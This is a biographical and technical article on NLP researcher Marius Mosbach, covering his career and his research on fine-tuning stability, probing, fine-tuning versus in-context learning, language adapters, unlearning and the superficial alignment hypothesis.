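# Marius Mosbach: career and research from Saarland University to Mila and McGill

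## Career from Saarbrücken to Montreal

Marius Mosbach is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for handling human language. He earned his doctorate at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, and moved to Montreal in March 2024 for a postdoctoral position at McGill University and the research institute Mila. Throughout his work, he has studied how adapting a language model to a particular task changes it. He has also examined what understanding such models is good for, especially whether findings about their inner workings change how people build or use them.

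Nearly all of Mosbach's papers have several authors. In his field, the first author is customarily the person who led the work, and on many of these papers that is a student or colleague.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and probing

Mosbach's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), describes the routine that has dominated NLP since 2018. The long first stage, pre-training, starts with a neural network whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are random. It adjusts those weights on large amounts of text until the network predicts words well. Nobody has to label the text, because the words to be predicted are already in it. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for one task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers could now start every task from the same pre-trained model instead of designing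 and training a separate one from scratch.

Mosbach's early work centres on BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT learns to predict words missing from its training sentences, using the words on both sides, while models of the GPT family learn to predict the next word from the words before it. GPT models can therefore do many tasks without further training, if the user phrases the task as a text to continue. BERT usually needs a small added classifier and a round of fine-tuning.

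Fine-tuning is supervised learning that starts from a pretrained model. The trainer has pairs of inputs x and correct labels y, and a loss function L that measures how far the model's prediction f(x) is from y. The aim is a low risk, R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], which is the expected loss over all the data the model might encounter. The full distribution of that data is unknown, so training lowers the average loss on the available examples. This can fail in two ways. Training may never reach a low loss even on those examples, which is a failure of optimisation, or it may reach one but produce a model that does badly on new examples, which is a failure of generalisation. Mosbach's best-known doctoral paper, on why fine-tuning BERT sometimes goes wrong, relies on this distinction.

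With in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model does the task without extra training or changes to its weights. The method became popular with GPT-3 in 2020, and it lets people with no background in machine learning adapt a model to their purpose. The term "adaptation" covers both in-context learning and fine-tuning.

Probing is a way to find out what a model has learned. A model turns each word or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. Researchers train a small classifier to predict a property from these representations, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. If the classifier succeeds, the representations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it when making its own predictions. Mosbach warns in the thesis that probing results alone can lead researchers to overestimate what a model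 has learned about language.

Probing is part of interpretability and analysis research, which aims to understand more deeply how language-processing systems behave or what happens inside them. Critics say the field produces little that other researchers can act on. Mosbach led a 2024 study that tried to measure whether they are right.

### Doctoral years at Saarland University

Mosbach wrote his doctorate under Dietrich Klakow in Klakow's Spoken Language Systems group. The German Research Foundation funded it through SFB 1102, a collaborative research centre at Saarland on "Information Density and Linguistic Encoding". The centre brings linguists and computer scientists together, and some of Mosbach's early papers are closer to its research than to machine learning. In 2019 he led a paper on incom.py, a software toolbox that calculates how much related languages differ. Two years later he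 co-authored a study, with Klára Jágrová as first author, of how well Czech readers understand Polish words and whether a language model's predictions track their comprehension.

Early on, Mosbach also worked on security. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, a paper first posted in October 2018, which Mosbach led with Maksym Andriushchenko among the co-authors, examined a family of defences meant to protect image classifiers against deliberately misleading inputs. The usual tests attack a classifier by following its gradients, which show how a small change in the input changes the output. The paper found that logit pairing can fool these attacks, so a defence can look strong because the test is weak. Mosbach also questions the tests themselves in much of the later work on language models.

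From 2020, Mosbach worked mainly on pre-trained language models. His thesis lists 22 papers from his doctoral period, four of which became its core chapters. He is first author of all four and of three of the other 18. Those 18 cover image captioning, argument quality, stereotypes and speech. Klakow co-authored 21 of the 22 papers.

Mosbach's personal site at the time listed an academic visit to Tel Aviv from 7 to 23 June 2022. It also listed invited talks at IBM in Tel Aviv and at three Israeli universities (Tel Aviv, Bar-Ilan and the Technion), all under the title "Unveiling Mysteries of Language Model Fine-tuning". He has had links with researchers trained or working in Israel ever since. The only one of the 22 papers without Klakow as a co-author is a nine-author preprint led by Yanai Elazar, on how the statistics of training data affect the facts a model produces. It appeared in July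 2022, only weeks after the visit, so the collaboration must already have been under way.

### The thesis and its examiners

The thesis's title page is dated 2023, but Mosbach defended it on 18 January 2024, for the degree of Doctor of Engineering (Dr.-Ing.) in the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science. The reviewers were Klakow and Jonathan Berant, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University. Vera Demberg of Saarland chaired the examination board, and Mareike Hartmann was its academic assistant. SFB 1102 dates the published version 19 February 2024 in its entry for Mosbach (2024), which is why some bibliographies cite the thesis under that year. Mosbach (2023) is a separate twelve-page paper with the same title, in the proceedings of the Big Picture Workshop of December 2023, which Elazar co-edited.

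Mosbach organises the thesis around weaknesses in how models are pre-trained and adapted. Fine-tuned models often give correct answers by relying on accidental patterns in the training data, even though other research finds that pre-trained models encode a good deal of knowledge about grammar and facts. Fine-tuning results can also vary widely when only the random seed changes, which is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. This is a practical nuisance and makes research hard to trust, because an apparent improvement may come from a lucky run or from comparison with an unlucky one. In-context learning had meanwhile emerged as an alternative to fine-tuning and was reputed to handle unfamiliar data better. But it is also sensitive to details such as the order of the examples, and Mosbach argues that nobody had compared the two methods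 fairly.

The four core chapters follow the pipeline from beginning to end:

- what pre-trained models know about English relative clauses
- how fine-tuning changes the linguistic information that probing finds
- why fine-tuning is unstable
- how fine-tuning and in-context learning compare on data unlike the training examples

The shared method is to test an explanation that the field accepts under tighter conditions. In the stability chapter, for example, Mosbach and his co-authors reject the two usual explanations and attribute the instability to optimisation.

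Mosbach ends his thesis by proposing research on how much adaptation can achieve without updating a model's weights, and on why some fine-tuned models generalise well while others with equally good training results do not. He also proposes work on modular adaptation, and on a longer pipeline in which developers train a model to follow instructions and fit it to human preferences before any task-specific fine-tuning. This last proposal is the closest to his later work in Montreal. His Mila directory page lists a paper that the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted in 2026 on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model gains its abilities in pre-training and that later training mainly makes them easy to access.

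### Mila, McGill and ServiceNow

Between his doctorate and his move to Montreal, Mosbach briefly held a postdoctoral post in Saarland University's department of language science and technology. The source for this is an undated ServiceNow biography, *Marius Mosbach*, which doesn't give dates for the post. If he started after his January defence, the post lasted about ten weeks at most.

Mosbach began working with Siva Reddy in March 2024, according to McGill NLP's *People*, which describes his subject as the analysis, adaptation and generalisation abilities of language models. Mila's *Siva Reddy* lists Reddy as an assistant professor of computer science and linguistics at McGill who was previously a postdoc in Stanford's NLP group, until 2019. Reddy's interests range from question answering and conversational systems to symbolic models of language, so Mosbach, who had trained among linguists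 in Saarbrücken, had not moved very far in subject. David Adelani, a co-author from the Saarland group, also supervises students in the McGill group, and Aravind Krishnan, another Saarland colleague whom Mosbach thanks in his thesis, became an intern with Reddy in October 2024.

Since autumn 2025, Mosbach and Reddy have jointly advised Tomás Vergara-Browne, a doctoral student who works on reasoning. Mosbach and Vergara-Browne had already co-authored the 2024 study of interpretability's impact.

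Mosbach has also been a visiting research scientist at ServiceNow, a business-software company with an AI research group in Montreal. The company's biography lists this position alongside his posts at Mila and McGill. According to the biography, he aims for reliable and controllable AI systems through a scientific understanding of the adaptation stage.

The last firm date for Mosbach's McGill position is around January 2026. McGill NLP named him as a current postdoctoral researcher on a list that also includes a master's student with that starting date. Mila's directory still listed him in autumn 2026, but without giving his position.

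### Collaborators

Klakow is Mosbach's most frequent co-author, and the two continued to work together after Mosbach's doctorate. The 2024 interpretability study is by Mosbach, Vagrant Gautam, Vergara-Browne, Klakow and Mor Geva, according to the *Marius Mosbach* page in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers.

Andriushchenko, who mainly researches the robustness of machine-learning systems, worked with Mosbach twice during Mosbach's doctorate. They worked first on logit pairing and then on the stability of fine-tuning BERT, published in 2021. Mosbach led the 2023 comparison of fine-tuning with in-context learning, with Tiago Pimentel and Shauli Ravfogel as co-authors and Elazar as last author. Elazar also led the preprint on training data, on which Mosbach was a middle author.

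Gautam, a friend from Mosbach's years in Saarbrücken, co-wrote two 2024 papers with him. One is the study of interpretability's impact, and the other is about ORCA, a method for fine-tuning a model on a kind of data it did not see in pre-training. Paloma Garcia de Herreros led the ORCA paper, and Mosbach is its last author, usually the senior supervisor's place. The page *Marius Mosbach* on NLPExplorer, a bibliography of the field, lists it next to a study led by Jesujoba Alabi on language adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fit a model to a new language. Geva, who studies the inner mechanisms of language models at Tel Aviv University, co-wrote both the adapter study and the interpretability study.

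Mosbach and Reddy began working together almost as soon as Mosbach arrived. LLM2Vec came out in April 2024, with Parishad BehnamGhader as first author and Mosbach and Reddy among the co-authors. It presents a method for turning a text-generating model into one that produces representations of whole texts for search and comparison.

### Prizes

Three papers with Mosbach among the authors have won prizes, and other people led all three.

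The earliest prize is a best paper award at COLING 2022, an international conference on computational linguistics, for *Adapting Pre-trained Language Models to African Languages via Multilingual Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Alabi, Adelani and colleagues, 2022). The paper addresses the large drop in performance that multilingual models show on languages missing from their pre-training, many of them African. The established remedy is to fine-tune a model on text in one new language at a time, while the paper's method adapts a single model to several languages together. Alabi and Adelani contributed equally as first authors, followed by Mosbach and Klakow. The evidence for the award comes from Mosbach himself, who announced it on his site on 21 October 2022 and mentioned it again in his thesis.

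The 2023 award from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is better documented. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) examined weakly supervised learning, in which cheap but error-prone rules, rather than people, label the training data. They found that researchers had greatly overestimated the benefit of sophisticated methods for coping with the errors. Those methods needed a small set of clean, hand-labelled examples to check progress, and simply fine-tuning on those examples worked better. Saarland University announced a Best Theme Paper Award for the paper, with Dawei Zhu as first author. The ACL Anthology lists both a Theme Paper Award and an Outstanding Paper Award for it. In his thesis, Mosbach uses the less specific "best paper award".

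The remaining prize came from the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child might encounter, at most 100 million words. It drew 31 papers and 162 models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) names two winners of the "most interesting paper" awards, which the organisers gave for analysis rather than leaderboard scores. Steuer, Mosbach and Klakow (2023) won the award for outstanding evaluation with *Large GPT-like Models are Bad Babies*. In addition to running the competition's own tests, Julius Steuer and his co-authors compared models with measures of the effort people spend processing language, and checked how those results correlated with scores on the BabyLM tasks. The organisers valued the paper for treating the models as candidate accounts of human language processing.

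## Doctoral research on fine-tuning language models, 2020 to 2023

When Mosbach began studying fine-tuning in 2020, researchers already knew that it could fail for no apparent reason. Two runs that differed only in their random seed might produce one useful classifier and one no better than guessing. BERT's developers had noticed this when fine-tuning the large version of their model on small datasets, so they ran fine-tuning several times and kept the best result.

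Over the next three years, Mosbach and his co-authors studied models that are small by today's standards. Many have well under a billion parameters (weights), and the largest has 30 billion.

### Why fine-tuning BERT failed

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow measured instability as the standard deviation of final performance across random seeds. They counted a run as failed if the model at the end of training did no better than always giving the most common answer. Most of their experiments used the 24-layer BERT-large and four English datasets from the GLUE benchmark. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), or whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI).

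Researchers had two explanations at the time. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill, here predicting missing words, as it learns a new one. Cheolhyoung Lee and colleagues had proposed a stabilising method called Mixout and credited its success to preventing forgetting.

To test this, Mosbach and his co-authors took three failed and three successful RTE runs and measured how well each model still predicted missing words in Wikipedia text. They then replaced the fine-tuned layers with the pre-trained ones, starting from the top. The failed models had become much worse at predicting missing words, but restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover this ability. The successful models showed the same pattern in a milder form.

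The failed models had not learned the new task either. Averaged over ten failed runs, the training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a model that gives each of two answers a probability of one half. The usual explanation, that models forget because they learn something new, therefore did not fit. Mosbach and his co-authors concluded that failed optimisation causes the forgetting, rather than the other way round.

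The other explanation for the instability was a shortage of data. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, and fine-tuning on it is notoriously unstable. But researchers usually trained for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the data, so a small dataset also meant few training steps. To separate the two effects, Mosbach and his co-authors took 1,000 examples each from CoLA, MRPC and QNLI and fine-tuned with 25 seeds. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data. They then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as a full-dataset run would take, which for CoLA meant 26 epochs, according to Mosbach's 2023 summary. The variance fell almost to its original level, with no failed runs on MRPC or QNLI and only one on CoLA. The instability therefore came from having too few training steps, although the models were still less accurate than those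 trained on all the data.

The failed runs all had vanishing gradients. Gradients measure how the loss would change with each weight, and training uses them to adjust the weights. They are computed backwards from the output through the layers and can shrink on the way. In a failed RTE run, the gradients were sizeable only near the top of the network and almost zero at the bottom. In a successful run they were also small at first, but they grew after about 70 steps and ended up nearly a hundred times as large as in the failed run. Vanishing gradients also explain the pattern of forgetting, since the top layers of a failed model keep changing while the rest barely change. RoBERTa and ALBERT, two close relatives of BERT, behaved the same way.

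Engineers normally prevent vanishing gradients in a new network by choosing its starting weights carefully. They can't do this in fine-tuning, because it starts from the pre-trained weights.

Mosbach and his co-authors also mapped the training loss on a plane through the weights of the pre-trained, failed and successful models. The failed run ended in a valley with high loss, and a ridge separated it from the valley the successful run reached. The maps for RTE, MRPC and CoLA looked much alike.

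Failed runs explained only part of the variation. Successful RTE runs with nearly the same training loss still differed noticeably in accuracy on examples held back from training, which is a problem of generalisation. Mosbach and his co-authors compared 450 models fine-tuned on RTE and found that accuracy did not drop even when training loss fell as low as 0.00001, which suggested that longer training was safe.

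### Bias correction and a new recipe

Part of the optimisation problem came from a missing line in the training code. Fine-tuning commonly relies on Adam, an algorithm that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). At each step it changes the weight by roughly the learning rate times m/√v. Both averages start at zero, so both are too low at first. The average of the squared gradient has the longer memory and takes longer to recover, and dividing by a number that is too small makes the steps too big. Adam's inventors therefore included a bias correction, which multiplies the learning rate at step t by

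√(1 − β2^t) / (1 − β1^t)

Here β1 and β2 set how slowly the two averages change. BERT's developers left the correction out. With the usual values, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the factor at step 1 is √0.001 / 0.1, or about 0.32. It falls for about a dozen steps and then climbs slowly towards 1:

| Step | Correction factor | Size of uncorrected step relative to corrected step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 times |
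| 10 | 0.15 | 6.5 times |
| 100 | 0.31 | 3.2 times |
| 470 | 0.61 | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.3 times |

A default run on RTE covers 2,491 examples three times in batches of 16, or about 470 steps. Without the correction, the steps are too big for the entire run. A three-epoch run on QNLI has nearly 20,000 steps, so only the early ones are too big. This helps explain why small datasets were blamed.

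The default settings already gave some protection through warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10% of steps, or only about 47 steps on RTE. Combining warm-up with bias correction clearly helped BERT and ALBERT, while RoBERTa, which was more stable to begin with, gained less. Training for longer at a lower learning rate also worked without bias correction.

Their recipe keeps BERT's learning rate of 2e-5 (0.00002), turns bias correction on and trains for 20 epochs instead of three. The warm-up still takes up the first 10% of steps, and the learning rate then falls steadily to zero. They compared the recipe with the default settings and with Mixout, using 25 seeds for each. Each cell gives the mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets:

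| Method | RTE (accuracy) | MRPC (F1 score) | CoLA (Matthews correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 50.9 (4.5) | 84.0 (3.9) | 45.6 (25.6) |
| Mixout | 65.3 (7.9) | 87.8 (3.8) | 51.9 (20.9) |
| New recipe | 67.3 (2.7) | 90.3 (0.8) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The standard deviation fell most on CoLA, from 25.6 to 1.8. The default's standard deviation on RTE looks modest only because so many of the runs were equally bad. Their mean is below the 53% that a program would get by always giving the most common answer. Mixout still produced the best single RTE model, at 74.4% against 71.1% for the recipe, so the recipe's advantage is in reliability and average performance. Each run with the recipe also takes nearly seven times as many steps as the default. Mosbach and his co-authors argue that this matters little on small datasets, especially as researchers no longer need so many runs to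 get a good one.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, reached similar conclusions at the same time. They traced the uncorrected version of Adam from BERT's code into several widely used software libraries. In their tests, 48% of RTE runs without the correction finished below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. They too recommended longer training. They found that BERT's top layers are a poor starting point for new tasks, and that resetting some of them to random values often helped. On RTE, this raised mean accuracy from 69.5% to 72.6% after three epochs, but the advantage shrank to less than a percentage point with longer training. After they fixed the optimisation, earlier stabilising methods such as Mixout made much less difference.

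### Random seeds in later models

The random seed still matters, although the later evidence is patchy. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results over five seeds on GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The variance in accuracy was 18.22 on RTE (a standard deviation of about 4.3 points), but only 0.07 on QQP, a much larger dataset. Researchers saw the same difference between small and large datasets in 2020.

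The random seed used in fine-tuning can affect a model's safety as well as its accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs for each setting that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed.

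*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that few researchers repeat the fine-tuning of large models with several seeds, because each run is expensive. One exception is *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which covers a 35-billion-parameter model that its developers trained with LoRA to reason in Greek. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was 4.4 percentage points, more than the effect of any change the developers tried to the data or the recipe. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The model still reasoned in Greek every time, so some results of fine-tuning are far more stable than others.

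These results confirm that a single run can mislead, but they don't show that vanishing gradients cause the variation in newer models. A spread of a few points among successfully trained models looks more like the generalisation problem that Mosbach and his co-authors left unsolved than the failed runs they fixed.

### What fine-tuning does to linguistic knowledge

In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020), Mosbach, Anna Khokhlova, Michael Hedderich and Klakow used probing to see what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Other researchers had taken better probe performance after fine-tuning as a sign that the model had gained linguistic knowledge, and worse performance as a sign that it had lost some.

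Mosbach and his colleagues fine-tuned the smaller "base" versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on CoLA, RTE, the film-review dataset SST-2 and the question-answering dataset SQuAD. They then trained linear probes on every layer to detect three kinds of changes to a sentence: two neighbouring words swapped, a noun or verb that doesn't belong, and two clauses in reverse order.

This kind of probe needs one list of numbers to represent the whole sentence. The authors tried both the representation of a special marker at the start of the sentence, which the fine-tuned classifier also uses, and the average of the representations of all the words and word pieces. Fine-tuning on CoLA improved the detection of swapped words in the upper layers by 4.7 points for BERT and 5.4 for RoBERTa when the probe used the marker, but by only about 1.5 and 1.7 points when it used the average. In most cases, fine-tuning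 did not improve on averaging the representations of the original pre-trained model.

Much of the information was therefore already spread across the sentence, and fine-tuning had gathered it in the marker. Support for this came from the model's attention, which determines how much each position in a sentence draws on the others. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on CoLA in the usual way, the marker drew on a wider range of words in the last three layers. Fine-tuning on averaged representations instead changed the model's attention much less.

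Fine-tuning on film reviews had the opposite effect. Detection of swapped words fell by 4.6 points for BERT and 7.2 for RoBERTa, and much of the loss remained with averaging. The models may have lost information about word order, which matters less for telling a good review from a bad one. They may also have kept it in a form that the linear probe couldn't use, since such a probe can only find information that a flat boundary can separate.

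The authors also checked how well the models still predicted missing words. Both BERT and RoBERTa got worse, more so after fine-tuning on the film reviews in SST-2 than on CoLA, and most of the change was in the last layers. This confirmed that the representations had changed a lot, but did not show whether the models had lost linguistic knowledge. The two tasks may also have had different effects simply because SST-2 is about eight times as large as CoLA, and in the probing experiments the models trained on it for roughly 2,100 steps, compared with 800 for CoLA.

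### Adapting models to African languages

Mosbach's other work on adaptation includes the prize-winning 2022 study of African languages, in which Alabi and colleagues continued the pre-training of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, on 17 African languages together with English, French and Arabic. In a test of finding names in text, the average score rose from 79.2 to 81.8, close to the 82.3 from adapting a separate copy of the model to each language. The gaps between the two approaches were smaller on news topics and sentiment, and with a larger version of XLM-R the single model scored slightly higher, at 83.4 against 83.2. The researchers also removed vocabulary that the African languages did not need, which cut the model from 270 million parameters to 140 million and made it more practical for users without powerful hardware. The smaller model scored 80.7 on names, but it did much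 worse than the full one on Amharic, which has its own script. For evaluation, they built a dataset of news topics in five African languages.

### Fine-tuning and in-context learning on equal terms

In-context learning's reputation for handling unfamiliar data better than fine-tuning came from studies that had mostly compared models of very different sizes. One study compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, which has 350 million. The RoBERTa model was also trained on a full training set, while GPT-3 received only a few examples.

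Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed these differences in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They used seven OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data. They gave each method 16 examples and repeated the experiment with ten different sets of examples. To keep the tasks similar, they fine-tuned the models to answer "Yes" or "No", as in a prompt, instead of adding a new classifier. They trained for 40 epochs with a warm-up, following the advice in the BERT stability paper.

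The models learned from RTE or from MNLI, a larger dataset for the same kind of task, and the authors then tested them on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" contains all the words of "The lawyer thanked the judge", but the second sentence does not follow from the first.

When the models were the same size, fine-tuning usually did as well as in-context learning or better. With 6.7 billion parameters, its average accuracy on HANS was 12 points higher after RTE and 9 points higher after MNLI. With 13 billion, the leads were 11 and 8 points. With 30 billion, the two methods were nearly level, with in-context learning 2 points ahead after RTE and no difference after MNLI. The same data appear to support the earlier belief if the models differ in size, since in-context learning in the 30-billion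 model beat fine-tuning in the 125-million model by 11 points on RTE.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning at 30 billion parameters, despite the near tie in the figures above. The result depends partly on which point in a fine-tuning run the model is taken from. Those figures come from models chosen for their accuracy on data like the training examples. The researchers also tried choosing models by their accuracy on HANS itself, which made fine-tuning look better, especially in smaller models. In practice, this requires some examples of the unfamiliar data, but they found that 50 could be enough to identify the best version from a run.

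Another advantage of fine-tuning is that it can use any number of examples, whereas 32 from RTE were already too many to fit in OPT's prompt. More data also improved the larger fine-tuned models' results on HANS. Results were similar with LoRA and with Pythia, another family of models. But the results of both fine-tuning and prompting varied a lot with the choice of examples, and neither method did well on a third dataset, QQP, where only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the most common answer.

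The evidence is limited to English classification tasks, basic versions of fine-tuning and in-context learning, and models not trained to follow instructions. Mosbach and his coauthors expected the trends to hold in larger models but lacked the resources to test this. Prompts have since become much longer, which removes one of the main restrictions on in-context learning.

Later results have been more mixed. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, learn new facts. In one test, the model was given descriptions of fictional celebrities that always began with the name, and then had to pick the name that matched a description. It got almost none right after fine-tuning, but scored nearly perfectly with the whole dataset in the prompt. In-context learning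 also did better on simple logical deductions, though it barely helped on some of the hardest questions.

The same researchers combined the two methods. They gave a model the training data in its prompt and had it write out rephrasings, reversals and inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. This closed the gap and often put fine-tuning ahead. The weakness therefore came partly from what the training data left unstated.

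Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) revisit the 2023 comparison in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They accept that Mosbach and colleagues partly equalised the conditions, but object to the use of natural-language datasets, which a model may have seen in pre-training. They also argue that accuracy and loss are not directly comparable between a fine-tuned model and one with a long prompt.

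Ghosh and colleagues instead taught 18 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, artificial languages generated by formal grammars, then checked whether each model assigned valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. Fine-tuning was better on the language the models had learned, although a few models did nearly as well with in-context learning. On related languages with altered grammar rules, the two methods tied, and both worked well only on the language most similar to the original. When the researchers returned to MNLI, they reproduced the 2023 finding that fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar data.

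The original finding still holds for the kind of task it tested, but not for every kind of generalisation. Fine-tuning can match or beat in-context learning when a model has to apply a classification task to harder sentences. In-context learning works better when a model has to reason from new facts, unless the training data also includes the inferences to be drawn from them.

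## Research on adapting language models, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, Mosbach and his co-authors have tried to determine whether an adapted model has learned something new or has only become better at using what it had already learned. They have done this by examining the internals of adapted models, trying to remove facts from them, and measuring how much information adaptation adds.

### Teaching a model a new language

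A developer can adapt an English model to write Hebrew by freezing its weights and training small networks, called adapters, added between its layers. In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) studied what these adapters do.

The researchers pre-trained their own 24-layer model on English Wikipedia, so that they knew which language it had seen, and adapted it separately to German, French, Hebrew and Arabic. Each layer represents a position in the text as a list of 1,024 numbers, x. The adapter squeezes the list down to 64 numbers, expands it again and adds the result to the original:

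new x = x + W2 σ(W1 x)

W1 and W2 are the adapter's trained weights, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. The researchers also retrained the input and output embeddings, which link word pieces to lists of numbers, because the model had been trained only on English.

Normally, a model turns only its last layer's output into a prediction of the next word piece. Alabi and his co-authors applied the same conversion after every layer and checked the language of the ten most likely word pieces. Few belonged to the new language from the second layer until just before the end, but their share jumped in the last two layers. The pattern was similar with LoRA and in a model whose pre-training data included a little German. In mBERT, which Google pre-trained on 104 languages, word pieces from the new language made up as much as 60% of the top predictions in the middle layers, and their share jumped again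 at the end.

The researchers then switched off adapters and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Switching off the adapter in one layer usually made little difference, but switching off either of the last two pushed perplexity above 100. In most other parts of the model, switching off three neighbouring adapters raised perplexity by up to 25 points for Arabic and Hebrew, and by less than 10 for German and French.

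The researchers rejected one possible explanation, that adapters store the new language in a part of the representation that the English model doesn't use. If that were true, disturbing that part should have done much more harm than disturbing numbers chosen at random, but both did substantial harm.

They found better support for the view that adapters build on the model's existing structure. The main directions that separate nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in English had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the matching directions in German and French, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would score close to zero, so the overlap is real but far from complete. The test did not include Arabic or Hebrew, the languages that needed more adaptation.

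### Removing facts

If adaptation mostly builds on what a model already contains, taking something out may be harder than adding to it. Unlearning aims to remove particular information, such as private details or dangerous instructions, without training a new model from scratch. A common approach is further training with a loss in two parts:

L = L_forget + α L_retain

The first part pushes the model away from the answers it should forget, while the second trains it on facts it should keep. The number α sets the balance between them. Most methods treat all unwanted facts alike, whether they are phone numbers or general knowledge such as Montreal being in Canada. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether that makes sense in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. Krishnan led the study during his internship with Reddy.

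The researchers invented 10,000 people and trained four small models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on their biographies. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others'. The researchers also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, and the models learned to answer about 80% of the questions about the other half. They then trained the models to forget some of those answers.

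After unlearning, the smallest model scored below 20% on questions about people's employers, however often the biographies had appeared. But when the researchers gave it the start of a biography and let it fill in the employer, it was still about 20 points better for the frequent biographies than for the rare ones. Larger models suppressed the answers while keeping even more of the biographies. When the researchers instead trained models to reply "I don't know", biography completion never fell below 98%, so the models had learned a new reply and kept the facts.

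The same difference appeared in OLMo-7B, a model whose pre-training text is public. The researchers counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital occurred close together in that text, then tried to remove 100 common or 100 rare facts at a time. Rare facts were easier to remove for the same damage to the model's other abilities. In some cases the model stopped giving a common fact when asked but still scored 99% or higher on a true-or-false test of such facts.

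The choice of test also affects how harmful unlearning looks. The models became worse at answering unrelated questions, but hardly changed on multiple-choice tests scored by the probabilities they gave to the answers. A developer who used only these multiple-choice tests could easily miss the damage. The results are encouraging for removing a private person's details, which are likely to be rare in the training data, but less so for removing information that many websites repeat. The study covers only methods that retrain the model, not those that locate and edit the parts where a fact is stored.

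### Defining superficial alignment

The superficial alignment hypothesis makes the broader claim that models gain little new knowledge after pre-training. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after fine-tuning a pre-trained model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples. They argued that alignment, here meaning training a model to work with users, mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

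Other researchers supported the superficial alignment hypothesis by adapting models with changes to very few weights, or with only a good prompt. These results were hard to compare, and it was unclear what would count against the hypothesis, because nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "superficial". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed bits as a common unit of measurement. Vergara-Browne led the work, with Pimentel and Mosbach as equal advisers.

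They had first tried sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that splits a model's representations into simpler features. They gave up after some months because autoencoders trained on the same model learned very different features, so they could not track what adaptation had changed.

Their eventual measure, task complexity, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task. For a task T and a target score δ, it is

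C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

where P is any program. A program that solves 90% of school maths problems would presumably be very long, since it has to understand English, plan the steps and do the sums. It can be much shorter if it has free access to the weights θ of a language model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two lengths is the information the model holds about the task. It can't be negative, because a program with access to the model can ignore it. It also can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the model's weights by more than a small constant, because a program without access to the model could include that description.

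The hypothesis is now that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available. The definition of a task's complexity extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to tasks with many possible inputs and imperfect scores. Vergara-Browne and his co-authors saw no principled way to decide what length counts as short or what score counts as high, so they plotted the best score they could get at each length.

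### Estimating the length

No algorithm can calculate task complexity in general, but every working program puts an upper bound on it. The researchers wrote Python programs in three ways and counted the bits in each script and in any data or weights stored with it. They did not count standard software libraries or the language model.

| Method | What the program stores | Where it usually did best |
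|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A compressed prompt with a few examples | Shortest programs |
| Fine-tuning on selected data | Compressed examples, on which the program trains the model before using it | Medium lengths |
| LoRA | The added weights, already trained | Longest programs |

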